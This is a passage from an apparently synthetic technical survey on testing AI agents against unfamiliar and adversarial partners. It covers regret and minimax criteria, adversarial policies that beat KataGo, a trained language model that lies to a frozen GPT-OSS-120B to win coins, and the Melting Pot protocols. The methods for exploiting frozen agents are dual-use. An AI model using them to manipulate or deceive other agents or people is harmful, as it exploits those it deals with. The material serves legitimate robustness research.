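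That requirement is hard to meet in an open market. Suppose agent A fails with every manipulative seller and with nobody else. Its failure rate under the prior in the table is 1%, but about one in twenty samples of 300 partners contains no manipulative seller, so the agent can get through the test without failing. If manipulative sellers later make up 20% of the market, it will fail in 20% of its deals. The tester can guard against this by testing the agent on a separate sample of 300 manipulative sellers, which bounds its failure rate with sellers of that kind. More generally, if no type of partner is more than k times as common after release as in the test, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold.

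A bound on one deal is also much weaker over a series of deals. An agent that fails in 1% of independent deals has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. It calculates how much depends on whether progress survives a failed attempt. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps, then at 97.5% confidence its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts, provided that every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress, the same test results support that 1% limit for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that no attempt in deployment is more likely to succeed than those in the test. A seller who remembers which arguments worked on the purchasing agent last month is like the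 agent that keeps its progress.

For very rare failures, the sample sizes become impractical. Bounding the failure rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 random draws without a failure. Sampling also cannot find the true minimum score. Testing 300 random partners gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the population would produce a score below the lowest one observed, but it does not show how low those scores would be.

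### Training for the worst prior

A developer who does not trust any particular prior can prepare for the worst one. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) develops this minimax-Bayes approach for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with unfamiliar partners without coordinating beforehand. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the developer chooses a policy π to maximise the expected score, and an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the prior β to minimise it.

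For a fixed policy, the worst prior puts all its weight on the partner with the lowest score, so a developer who solves this game also maximises the minimum score. The game has a *value*, meaning that the result is the same whether the developer or nature commits first:

max_π min_β U(π, β) = min_β max_π U(π, β).

The proof is short when there is one focal agent, a finite number of partners and a finite game with a fixed number of steps. A policy that acts partly at random is then equivalent to a probability distribution over a finite set of deterministic policies, and the prior is a probability distribution over the partners. The expected score is linear in each distribution, so the minimax theorem applies. A policy that solves the game has an expected score of at least the game's value under every prior over the same partners.

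The same argument works for regret, where nature picks the prior that maximises expected regret. In the table, agent C's maximum regret of 15 is the lowest of any single agent, but a developer can do better by using B for a random fifth of deals and C for the rest. Expected regret is then 13 with honest sellers, 9 with hard bargainers and 13 with manipulative ones. Nature can keep expected regret from falling below 13 by making 40% of sellers honest and 60% manipulative, so 13 is the value of the game. But this is an average over the random choice of agent, and regret is still 25 when B meets an honest seller.

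All of this concerns partners in the training population. For partners outside it, Villin and colleagues measure how much two partners differ by adding up the differences in their action probabilities in each situation and taking the largest sum. Suppose every real partner is within distance ε of some training partner, the interaction lasts T steps, and no step can gain or lose more than r. The minimum score of a policy trained for the worst case is then less than εT²r/2 below its value in training. For a policy trained on regret, maximum regret rises by less than εT²r. The average has no comparable guarantee, because all the real partners might resemble the worst one in training.

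These bounds are loose because they grow with the square of the interaction's length. In a 20-step exchange, ε has to be below 0.005 to keep the possible loss under the largest single-step reward. It is hard to see how a developer could establish such closeness for a seller that writes free text.

Villin and colleagues tested the approach on reinforcement-learning agents in two games. The first was a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 4 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The agents trained with nine simple partners, such as one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move, then met 512 new partners within ε = 0.5 of those nine. In the second game, two cooks prepare and deliver tomato soup in a shared kitchen. The researchers generated ten training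 partners and ten test partners separately by the same method. The results with the test partners were as follows.

| Training method | Dilemma: average | Minimum | Maximum regret | Cooking: average | Minimum | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise minimum score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimise maximum regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
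| Equal weight on all partners | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Copies of itself only | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the first two methods did best on its own criterion. The agent trained for the worst case defects most of the time. This guarantees it one point per round, or 3 in total, even against a partner that always defects. Two copies of this agent also get only 3 each. They could have got 12 each by cooperating, which explains the maximum regret of 9. During training, nature kept matching the agent with the partner that always defects, so it hardly learned how to respond to cooperation.

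The changes from training to test were much smaller than the bounds allow. For example, the regret-trained agent's maximum regret rose from 3.79 to 4.35, while the bound allows a rise of up to 22.5 in a game where scores cannot exceed 15.

In the cooking game, worst-case training nearly doubled the minimum score compared with equal weighting. It also produced a higher average score with the training partners, 266.9 against 209.7. Equal weighting had therefore not found the policy with the best average, so the gain probably comes partly from easier learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting prior acts as a curriculum. They suspect that inaccurate estimates of the best responses limited the regret method's performance.

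For a safety tester, the drop in the minimum score from training to test matters most. The agent trained for the worst case scored at least 225.3 with every training partner, but only 66.0 with the worst new partner. The same procedure produced both groups of partners, with only the random seed changed. An agent's lowest score with ten known partners can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do with an unfamiliar one.

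### Measuring the best achievable score

To calculate regret, a tester needs U*(σ) for every partner, which usually means training a separate best response to each. In small games, the tester can calculate it exactly. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this for five commercial language models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In their game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability. The researchers placed each model among five scripted partners and found the best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves.

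Only 186 of the 1,000 games were exactly optimal. In all 186, the best response was to pay an equal share of the target, which most of the models tended to do anyway. When the five partners always paid the maximum, the pool reached its target without the sixth player, so the best response was to keep all 40 units. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave away 4.5 units on average and xAI's Grok 4.20 gave away about 33, and these amounts are also their regrets. When the partners never paid anything, the target was out of reach. At a 90% risk of loss, the best achievable score was then 4 units, so even a model that gave away everything would have had a regret of only 4.

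Some of an agent's regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to find out what kind of partner it faces, while the best response it is compared with is chosen with full knowledge of that partner. Huynh and colleagues therefore also counted payments made after the outcome was already certain. With the partners that never paid, Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B each wasted more than 11 units on such payments, and the other three models wasted 0.2 or less. Arithmetic mistakes may explain some of these payments, since the models had to add up the pool themselves. Regret also measures how far the models fell short of the best possible payoff, although the prompt never told them to maximise their own payoff.

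The game also shows that the results depend heavily on what U measures. When the partners are generous, an agent has zero regret only if it contributes nothing and benefits from their contributions. A developer who considers this a failure has to include the harm to partners in U, because none of the three criteria otherwise accounts for it.

Regret also depends on the available options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of feasible policies does not generally hold for another. Suppose an escrow service becomes available, and using it raises the best possible score with a manipulative seller from 45 to 70. If the three agents in the table do not use the service, they behave as before, but their maximum regrets rise to 60, 30 and 40. Agent B now has the lowest maximum regret,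 instead of C.

### Searching for partners without breeding saboteurs

A developer can also use regret to create new test partners, by training partners with which the focal agent scores far below what is achievable. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train reinforcement-learning agents for cooperative games, in which all players share one reward. It defines *cooperative regret* as the team's expected reward when a partner plays with its best response, minus the expected reward when the same partner plays with the focal agent. ROTATE repeatedly trains a partner to increase this regret, adds that partner to a collection, and then trains the focal agent with partners drawn evenly from the collection.

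An agent often cannot achieve zero regret with every partner. Wang and colleagues give the example of two agents that each reach for one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. If the focal agent takes the first object with probability p, and success is worth 1, its regret is p with the first partner and 1 − p with the second, so its maximum regret is at least 0.5. Each of the two ways of dividing the objects is a *convention*, a way of behaving that works only if everyone follows it. A purchasing agent faces the same problem with the two readings of the "deadline" field if it cannot ask which one the seller uses.

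A search that always looks for the highest regret can stall on cases where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this for agents that learn to solve mazes. If two mazes look identical to the agent but require opposite turns, the search keeps returning to them and neglects ordinary mazes with lower regret, on which the agent could still improve.

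The same problem affects a ranking by maximum regret. An agent that scored 80, 45 and 30 in the table would tie with C at a maximum regret of 15, despite doing worse with both honest sellers and hard bargainers. To address this in training, Beukman and colleagues hold the agent's behaviour fixed in the highest-regret cases, minimise the maximum regret over the rest, and repeat. A tester can similarly break a tie by comparing the next-highest regrets.

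The search may also produce partners that are useless to everyone. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the partner chooses between X and Y. If it chooses X, the team gets 5 whatever the focal agent does, so regret is zero. If it chooses Y, the team gets 1 or 0 depending on the focal agent's action, so regret can be as high as 1. A partner trained only to increase regret will choose Y, so every focal agent gets at most 1 instead of 5.

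Wang and colleagues' first correction adds a bonus, with weight λ, for the reward that the partner achieves with its best response. Let R_max be the highest reward that any partner can achieve with its best response, and R_min the lowest reward that any partner can cause with the focal agent. The bonus guarantees that the new partner and its best response together achieve at least

(λ R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1).

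If R_max is 100 and R_min is 0, a weight of 1 guarantees 50 and a weight of 4 guarantees 80. This *competence bound* has a loophole because it covers only interactions from the start. Suppose a seller gives excellent service to any buyer whose first message contains a certain phrase and wastes everybody else's time. It performs very well with its best response, a buyer that knows the phrase. With the purchasing agent it produces enormous regret, and once the agent has sent a first message without the phrase, no buyer could rescue the deal. Wang and colleagues say that an objective encourages *sabotage* if a partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the focal agent.

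ROTATE closes most of this loophole by measuring both regret and the bonus from situations throughout the interaction, including those the partner reaches with the focal agent. A similar bound then applies to the average over these situations, but not to each one. In a five-round game with an explicit sabotage move, partners trained on plain regret measured from the start were almost certain to sabotage in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. With a weight of 5 on the first correction, the average probability of sabotage was still 21%. Applying the bonus throughout the interaction reduced it to zero when the weights were high enough.

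Wang and colleagues then compared ROTATE with six other training methods on a food-gathering game and five kitchen layouts, using 9 to 13 unfamiliar but competent partners for each. ROTATE had both the highest average score and the highest minimum score on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a kitchen where each cook could finish dishes alone, the best method was training with partners that simply minimise the team's reward. That method did very badly where cooperation was essential. In the food-gathering game, its teams collected 19% of the food, compared with 90% for ROTATE.

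With its least suitable partner, ROTATE achieved only 34% to 79% of the estimated best score, depending on the task. With partners trained to imitate recorded human players, it had the highest average on two of five layouts, and no other method was significantly better on the remaining three. The best responses were approximate, which may bias the regret estimates.

The competence bound assumes that partners act in good faith, which suits cooks in a shared kitchen better than sellers in an open market. A tester who applied it to the purchasing agent would exclude the seller who wants only the deposit. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that each partner's policy must be optimal for some possible partner of its own. If "optimal" means most profitable for the seller, this condition may still allow a fraudster,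 whose policy may be the best one to use on a gullible buyer. Competent partners are suitable for testing cooperation, but a developer also needs separate tests with hostile ones.

### Choosing a criterion for a safety decision

The average works well when losses are small, frequent and able to offset one another, and the tester can sample the population of partners. For example, a manufacturer that buys only from forty contracted suppliers could reasonably use it to compare prices paid. The average is a poor guide to rare, severe losses, as agent A's average of 86.5 shows.

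Villin and colleagues recommend using the minimum score when falling below some threshold is unacceptable, as with casualties in surgery. The spending cap is one such requirement. Before comparing agents, the tester should set aside partners with which no agent could do well, or the ranking may depend on them alone. The report to the deployer should still include results with these partners, because the deployer may decide to keep the agent out of a market where they are common.

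Regret is useful for finding avoidable failures because it accounts for how difficult each partner is. The main objection is that it overlooks absolute harm. If every possible policy loses €9,000 to a fraudster, an agent that loses €9,000 has zero regret. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) gives a milder example from a simulated team game with flags in different positions. An adversary that minimises the team's payoff favours a position where the payoff is low whatever the team does. An adversary that maximises regret favours a position where the payoff is higher but the team can fall further short of the best possible result.

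The objection is weaker when the agent can refuse to deal and score zero. The best achievable score is then at least zero, so any loss means regret at least as large. The objection is stronger when refusing does harm, for instance when the production line will stop without brackets or a car is already boxed in on a highway. Even when refusing scores zero, regret does not distinguish a loss from a missed gain. An agent that loses 35 when its best option was to walk away has the same regret as one that earns 60 when it could have earned 95.

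A developer can deal with this by first setting a minimum absolute score, then using regret only to compare the agents that meet it. A minimum of 25 with the three original sellers excludes agent A. Agent C then beats B on both maximum regret and average score, but scores 10 points lower with manipulative sellers. If those 10 points represent a slightly worse price for the bracket, C is the better choice, but if they represent a greater chance of losing the whole deposit, the minimum was too low.

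## Training an adversary against a fixed agent

Agent B's minimum score of 40 depended on which sellers the developer thought of including. A seller designed to defeat Agent B could push its score much lower, but a random sample of sellers would almost never contain one. The developer can look for such a seller by training an *adversarial policy*, a policy trained to make one fixed agent fail, using only legal moves or messages.

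### How the procedure works

The tester first freezes the focal agent by fixing its model version, instructions, tools and randomness settings. A frozen purchasing agent may still answer the same message differently between runs, but the probability of each answer stays the same. The tester then sets a reward for the adversary, a second agent that plays the seller. The adversary might earn one point each time the purchasing agent pays a deposit for brackets that do not exist. It negotiates thousands of times, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the messages that led to rewards more likely. Finally, the tester freezes the adversary too and counts the focal agent's failures in fresh runs.

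Freezing the focal agent makes the search much easier. When two agents learn at once, each faces a partner that keeps changing. When only one learns, the other is just part of its surroundings, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out. Suppose the adversary takes action a in state s, the focal agent takes action b, and T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that state s′ follows. Because b comes from the fixed policy π, the adversary faces the transition probabilities

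T_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

These stay constant during training, so the tester can use any standard algorithm for a single learner.

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so the adversary's best response to the focal agent is also the worst partner the focal agent could meet. Training rarely finds the exact best response. If it finds a partner σ′, the tester learns only that

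min_σ U(π, σ) ≤ U(π, σ′),

and the true worst-case score may be lower still. In very small games the tester can close this gap. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the opponent's best response exactly by linear programming, on the grounds that fixed test opponents can reward brittle agents. Go and free-text bargaining are far too large for this.

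The adversary also needs access to the focal agent. With *black-box* access it sees only the agent's actions or messages, which was enough for Gleave and colleagues. With *gray-box* access it can also run the agent's neural network on any input, including situations that never came up in play. *White-box* access adds the network's weights. In every case the adversary must be able to start over many times and learn whether each attempt succeeded. A vendor testing its own agent can arrange all of this.

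### From simulated robots to Go

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by *self-play*, meaning practice against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% after training for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and observing them made the runner move badly. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary. A blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1%, so unusual behavior alone did not explain the result. The attack was less successful in a sumo game where falling over means losing, and the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three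 focal agents.

These robots were not very capable, so a stronger agent might not have had this weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

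In a method the researchers call *victim-play*, the adversary plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which requires gray-box access. It starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and faces stronger ones as it improves.

The first adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule about when it may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They repeated the procedure against the patched program and got an adversary that used a different strategy. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate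 of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

Training this *cyclic* adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where one move can take over an hour on good consumer hardware. Human amateurs beat it easily. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but both programs are superhuman and the adversary plays poor Go. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to play its strategy without computer help, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

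### Three defences that did not hold

Such a flaw should be easy to fix in Go, since the moves are few and any novice can learn the correct response to the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developers adopted the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The updated program stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the updated program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute used in the defence. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

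For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This tested whether the convolutional design had caused the flaw.

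| Defence | New adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of defender's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Same larger-ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
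| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Continued from ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Same continued adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Separately trained, first | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Same first adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| | Separately trained, second | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Every adversary in the table searched with 600 visits per move. The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary used as a starting point, which explains the last row. The transformer program took only 563 GPU-days to train, while its adversary started from the original cyclic adversary, which had already taken 2,223 GPU-days. The attack on the transformer shows that convolutional networks are not the cause of the flaw, but the additional training alone took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer program.

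The defences did make attacks harder, as the falling win rates at higher visit counts show. Stopping any one known attack also took relatively little compute. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer suggests that so many attacks remain because ring-shaped positions come in an enormous number of varieties that rarely arise in KataGo's practice games, and because training doesn't push an adversary to find more weaknesses once it has found one or two. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID. Instead of training an adversary, MADRID searches directly for many different situations in which an agent plays badly.

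Later studies have applied this procedure to other game-playing systems. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against frozen versions of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and found that the opponents gained less as the agent's self-play continued. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained exploiters until they stopped improving, and found that a policy that had learned alone was easier to exploit than almost all the policies that had learned in two-player games. Practice with opponents therefore seems to make agents harder to exploit, although the KataGo results show that it can leave serious weaknesses.

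### Language-model agents

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) applies the same procedure to language models. In its game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, each player gets a share proportional to their request.

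Two honest players give all ten coins to whoever values them more, for a total of 100 per round. Each player values the coins more in half the rounds on average, so each averages 50 per round. Two greedy players both ask for all ten coins and get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

The adversary was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, trained to maximise its own payoff. Its frozen partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, running at low reasoning effort. The adversary did poorly at first, but after roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit its partner, and the gap between their scores kept growing. In one transcript, the adversary has scissors and GPT-OSS-120B has rock. The adversary falsely claims that scissors beat rock, so it values the coins more and should get more of them. GPT-OSS-120B accepts this and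 reasons only about the arithmetic. Each of the three runs took about 56 hours on a single GPU.

With OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, which the researchers could reach only through a paid interface, the same pattern appeared only after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues ran that attack once, and it cost about $300 in fees in addition to the GPU time. Both targets used low reasoning effort, and neither is among the strongest current models, so the number of steps is weak evidence of what an attack on a newer agent would cost.

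The researchers also trained an agent that the same attack did not exploit. Their method, *Advantage Alignment*, changes which actions training reinforces. The *advantage* of an action is how much better the player's later payoffs are than the average in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action at time t in proportion to the player's own advantage, A¹_t. Advantage Alignment uses

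A¹_t + βγ A²_t Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹_k

instead, where A² is the partner's advantage, β sets the weight of the added term, and γ gives less weight to earlier rounds. If the player has done well recently, the sum is positive, and training also strengthens actions that help the partner. If the player has done badly, the sum is negative, and training strengthens actions that hurt the partner. The resulting policy resembles tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

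Tit-for-tat discourages exploitation in the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5. Over ten rounds, a partner that always defects scores 50 against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against tit-for-tat. A partner that always cooperates with tit-for-tat scores 30. It could score 32 by defecting only in the last round, so a partner that knows when the game will end still has a small incentive to defect.

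Piche and colleagues trained new selfish agents against eight frozen Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split, and the selfish agents learned to cooperate because that gave them the highest reward. But an agent that is always greedy is also hard to exploit, and two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs had ended in greedy behaviour, so a tester also has to check how the agent treats cooperative partners. When paired with one another, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 41.6 per round, well above the 27.5 for greedy agents. Against greedy agents trained beforehand, they still lost slightly, averaging 26.2 to their partners' 30.0. The method also failed on a second model, Olmo3 7B, where all three training runs broke down, though the researchers had not tuned the settings for it.

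### Search budget as part of the result

Good results with ordinary partners do not show how badly an agent could do with one trained against it. KataGo had a strong record against professional Go players, but it lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat.

An agent that withstands one adversary may still lose to another, so a failed attack is limited evidence of robustness. After nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues trained one new adversary for 1,401 GPU-days, and its win rate levelled off at 4% against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A tester who stopped there might have called the defence a success. But the adversary that continued from the ninth round, with 7,337 GPU-days of training, won 59% at the same setting. Three adversaries from earlier rounds had also done poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against. The final adversary beat those versions too, so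 the researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the agent at a given rate while using no more compute per move than the agent. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on this amount. A copy of the agent beats it half the time, so the agent's own training compute is always enough for a 50% win rate, and an attack is informative when it needs much less.

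The same caution applies to the newer models in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which uses a version of matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses. For each prompt, the researcher fitted an opponent to half of a model's choices and tested it on the other half. The opponent earned 26% more than its equilibrium payoff against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, 24% more against OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 16% more against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Haiku could use a randomising tool, the fitted opponent did 1.5% worse than equilibrium. But the data don't rule out a gain of up to 14% for an opponent that knew Haiku's exact probabilities.

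The fall in leakage that Huang and colleagues measured has a similar limitation, because the opponent model in their training method did not learn.

A useful test report states the budget along with the result. For the purchasing agent, it might state that none of five adversaries, each with 10,000 negotiations and black-box access, obtained the deposit in more than 2% of fresh runs. It should also give the training algorithm, the model the adversary started from and the focal agent's reasoning setting, since KataGo's losses varied so much with its search. A failed attack is more convincing evidence if the same method works on a weaker agent. In Piche and colleagues' tests, the algorithm that failed against Advantage Alignment had succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B. However, the failed attacks took about 12 GPU-hours each, compared with 56 against GPT-OSS-120B, although part of the difference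 may be because the smaller partner answers faster.

### Commerce, updates and limited access

Much of this evidence comes from zero-sum games, but buying brackets is not zero-sum. Both sides gain from a sale, and few sellers care only about hurting the buyer. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving. A successful attack there need not reveal a fixable flaw.

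Even a company with no malicious intent has a commercial reason to train an adversary, because once a deal is worthwhile for both sides, every cent on the price moves money from one to the other. Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained a language-model seller that matched or beat far larger models at capturing the gains from trade. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did the same for a buyer, which trained against a single frozen seller. The buyer's reward for a deal was (B − P) / |B − C|, where B is its budget, P is the final price and C is the seller's cost. For brackets that cost €1.20 to make and a budget of €2, a price of €1.40 would earn 0.75. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, then its negotiations often deadlocked, and finally it learned to persuade.

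During this training, the software blocked any reply in which the seller went below its own cost, so that the buyer would not learn to rely on such mistakes. A safety test is meant to find those mistakes, so the tester should keep the block only if the deployed agent has the same one. The tester of the purchasing agent should also train two kinds of adversary. One maximises the seller's profit, which represents the likely threat. The other maximises the buyer's loss, which gives a harsher limit but may produce sellers that no real company would deploy.

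Vendors keep updating their agents, and an update can disable an adversary trained against a frozen version. After KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a newer version at 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same trick. An update therefore forces the attacker to train again but does not necessarily remove the underlying flaw. Testing against a frozen agent is also realistic because, as Gleave and colleagues note, developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then keep it fixed. Even when agents are updated, an attack like the one on GPT-OSS-120B takes little more than two days, which would fit between most updates. Testers should therefore repeat the attack on each new version, starting from the stored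 adversaries.

The objection about access is stronger. Fifty training steps at 64 games each take about 3,200 games, and a manufacturer would probably notice a seller who broke off and restarted negotiations that often. The seller could instead license the same purchasing agent and practise in private, or train against a substitute. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* trains its attacker mostly on a learned model of the other agents. Liu and colleagues trained a negotiating buyer against one seller, and it also did well against stronger sellers it had never faced. Transfer can be much weaker until a person understands the trick and adapts it. For example, the cyclic adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero.

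A vendor can restart its own agent as often as it likes, so it can find more weaknesses with the same amount of compute than most attackers would. After release, though, many sellers can search for weaknesses at once, and one that finds a reliable trick can share it with the others.

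## Testing against partners the developer has not seen

An adversary trained against the purchasing agent acts like a seller who has studied it. But most sellers will be unfamiliar with the agent and unknown to its developers. Developers can reproduce these conditions before release by having someone else test the finished agent with *held-out partners*, which the developers could not see or train against. If the agent has only learned the habits of its practice partners, it will perform worse with the held-out ones.

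Researchers were testing strategies against unknown partners before language-model agents existed. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which researchers submitted strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing what the others would submit. Since about 2010, researchers have also studied how agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, a problem called ad hoc teamwork.

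### Separating the rules from the population

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, turned the idea into a standard protocol for reinforcement-learning agents. Each test, called a *scenario*, has two parts. The *substrate* is everything except the players, including the map, the objects and the rules for earning reward. The *background population* is the set of players that the tester supplies. Developers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but they never get access to the background population. The tester then puts the agents into the scenario with no further training.

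Because the agents already know the substrate, a fall in their score is probably due to the unfamiliar players. Separating the substrate from the players also makes new tests easier to create, since a tester can change the players instead of designing another game. Melting Pot started with more than 80 scenarios on 21 substrates. To make a hidden player, the researchers chose a behaviour, trained an agent with a reward for it, and checked the result in 10 to 30 trial episodes. In one game, berries grow only if somebody cleans a river, and one hidden player cleans only while others are cleaning.

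The researchers trained agents with three algorithms, in a selfish version that maximised each agent's own reward and a prosocial version that maximised the group's. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish ones when they played among themselves, but these prosocial agents scored much closer to random play with the hidden players. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes an extended version of the suite, calls this kind of overfitting extremely brittle. In the river game, however, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

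### Resident and visitor tests

Suppose eight manufacturers use AI agents to buy 5,000 brackets each. The supplier charges €2 per bracket, or €1.80 if at least six manufacturers commit to a joint order by Friday, so a successful joint order would save each participant €1,000. The prices, the deadline and the message format are part of the substrate. When one manufacturer's agent is being tested, the other seven agents are the population.

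In a *resident* test, copies of the focal agent outnumber the unfamiliar agents, for instance six to two. In a *visitor* test, copies of the focal agent are the minority, such as one copy with seven unfamiliar agents. An agent can pass either test and fail the other.

A version of the purchasing agent might commit only after it has seen five others commit. It does well as a visitor if five strangers commit early. In the resident test, each of the six copies waits for five commitments, but the two strangers can supply only two, so all eight manufacturers pay €2. Resident tests detect such failures, which arise when many agents follow the same rule. They also show whether a minority can exploit the majority. A stranger who persuades one copy to pay a "coordination fee" can probably use the same argument on the other five.

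Another version announces its commitment at once, but places its order only after counting six announcements in its own standard wording. Six copies recognise one another's announcements and get the discount. When the agent visits seven strangers who phrase their commitments differently, it counts only its own announcement and buys alone at €2. Visitor tests detect this inability to recognise and follow other agents' conventions.

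A vendor needs both tests because it does not know how well its product will sell. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company whose self-driving cars might remain a small minority on the road or quickly become the majority. They also use a third test, *universalization*, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. It needs no hidden partners, so a developer can run it at any time. In one of Melting Pot's chemistry games, a group of agents did well in the other scenarios but badly in the universalization test, because some members had specialised and relied on the others to behave in particular ways.

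### The Concordia Contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that applied the protocol to language-model agents at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Each team wrote only the scaffold, and the organisers ran every entry on the same model, Google's open model Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams with more money could not gain an advantage by using a stronger one.

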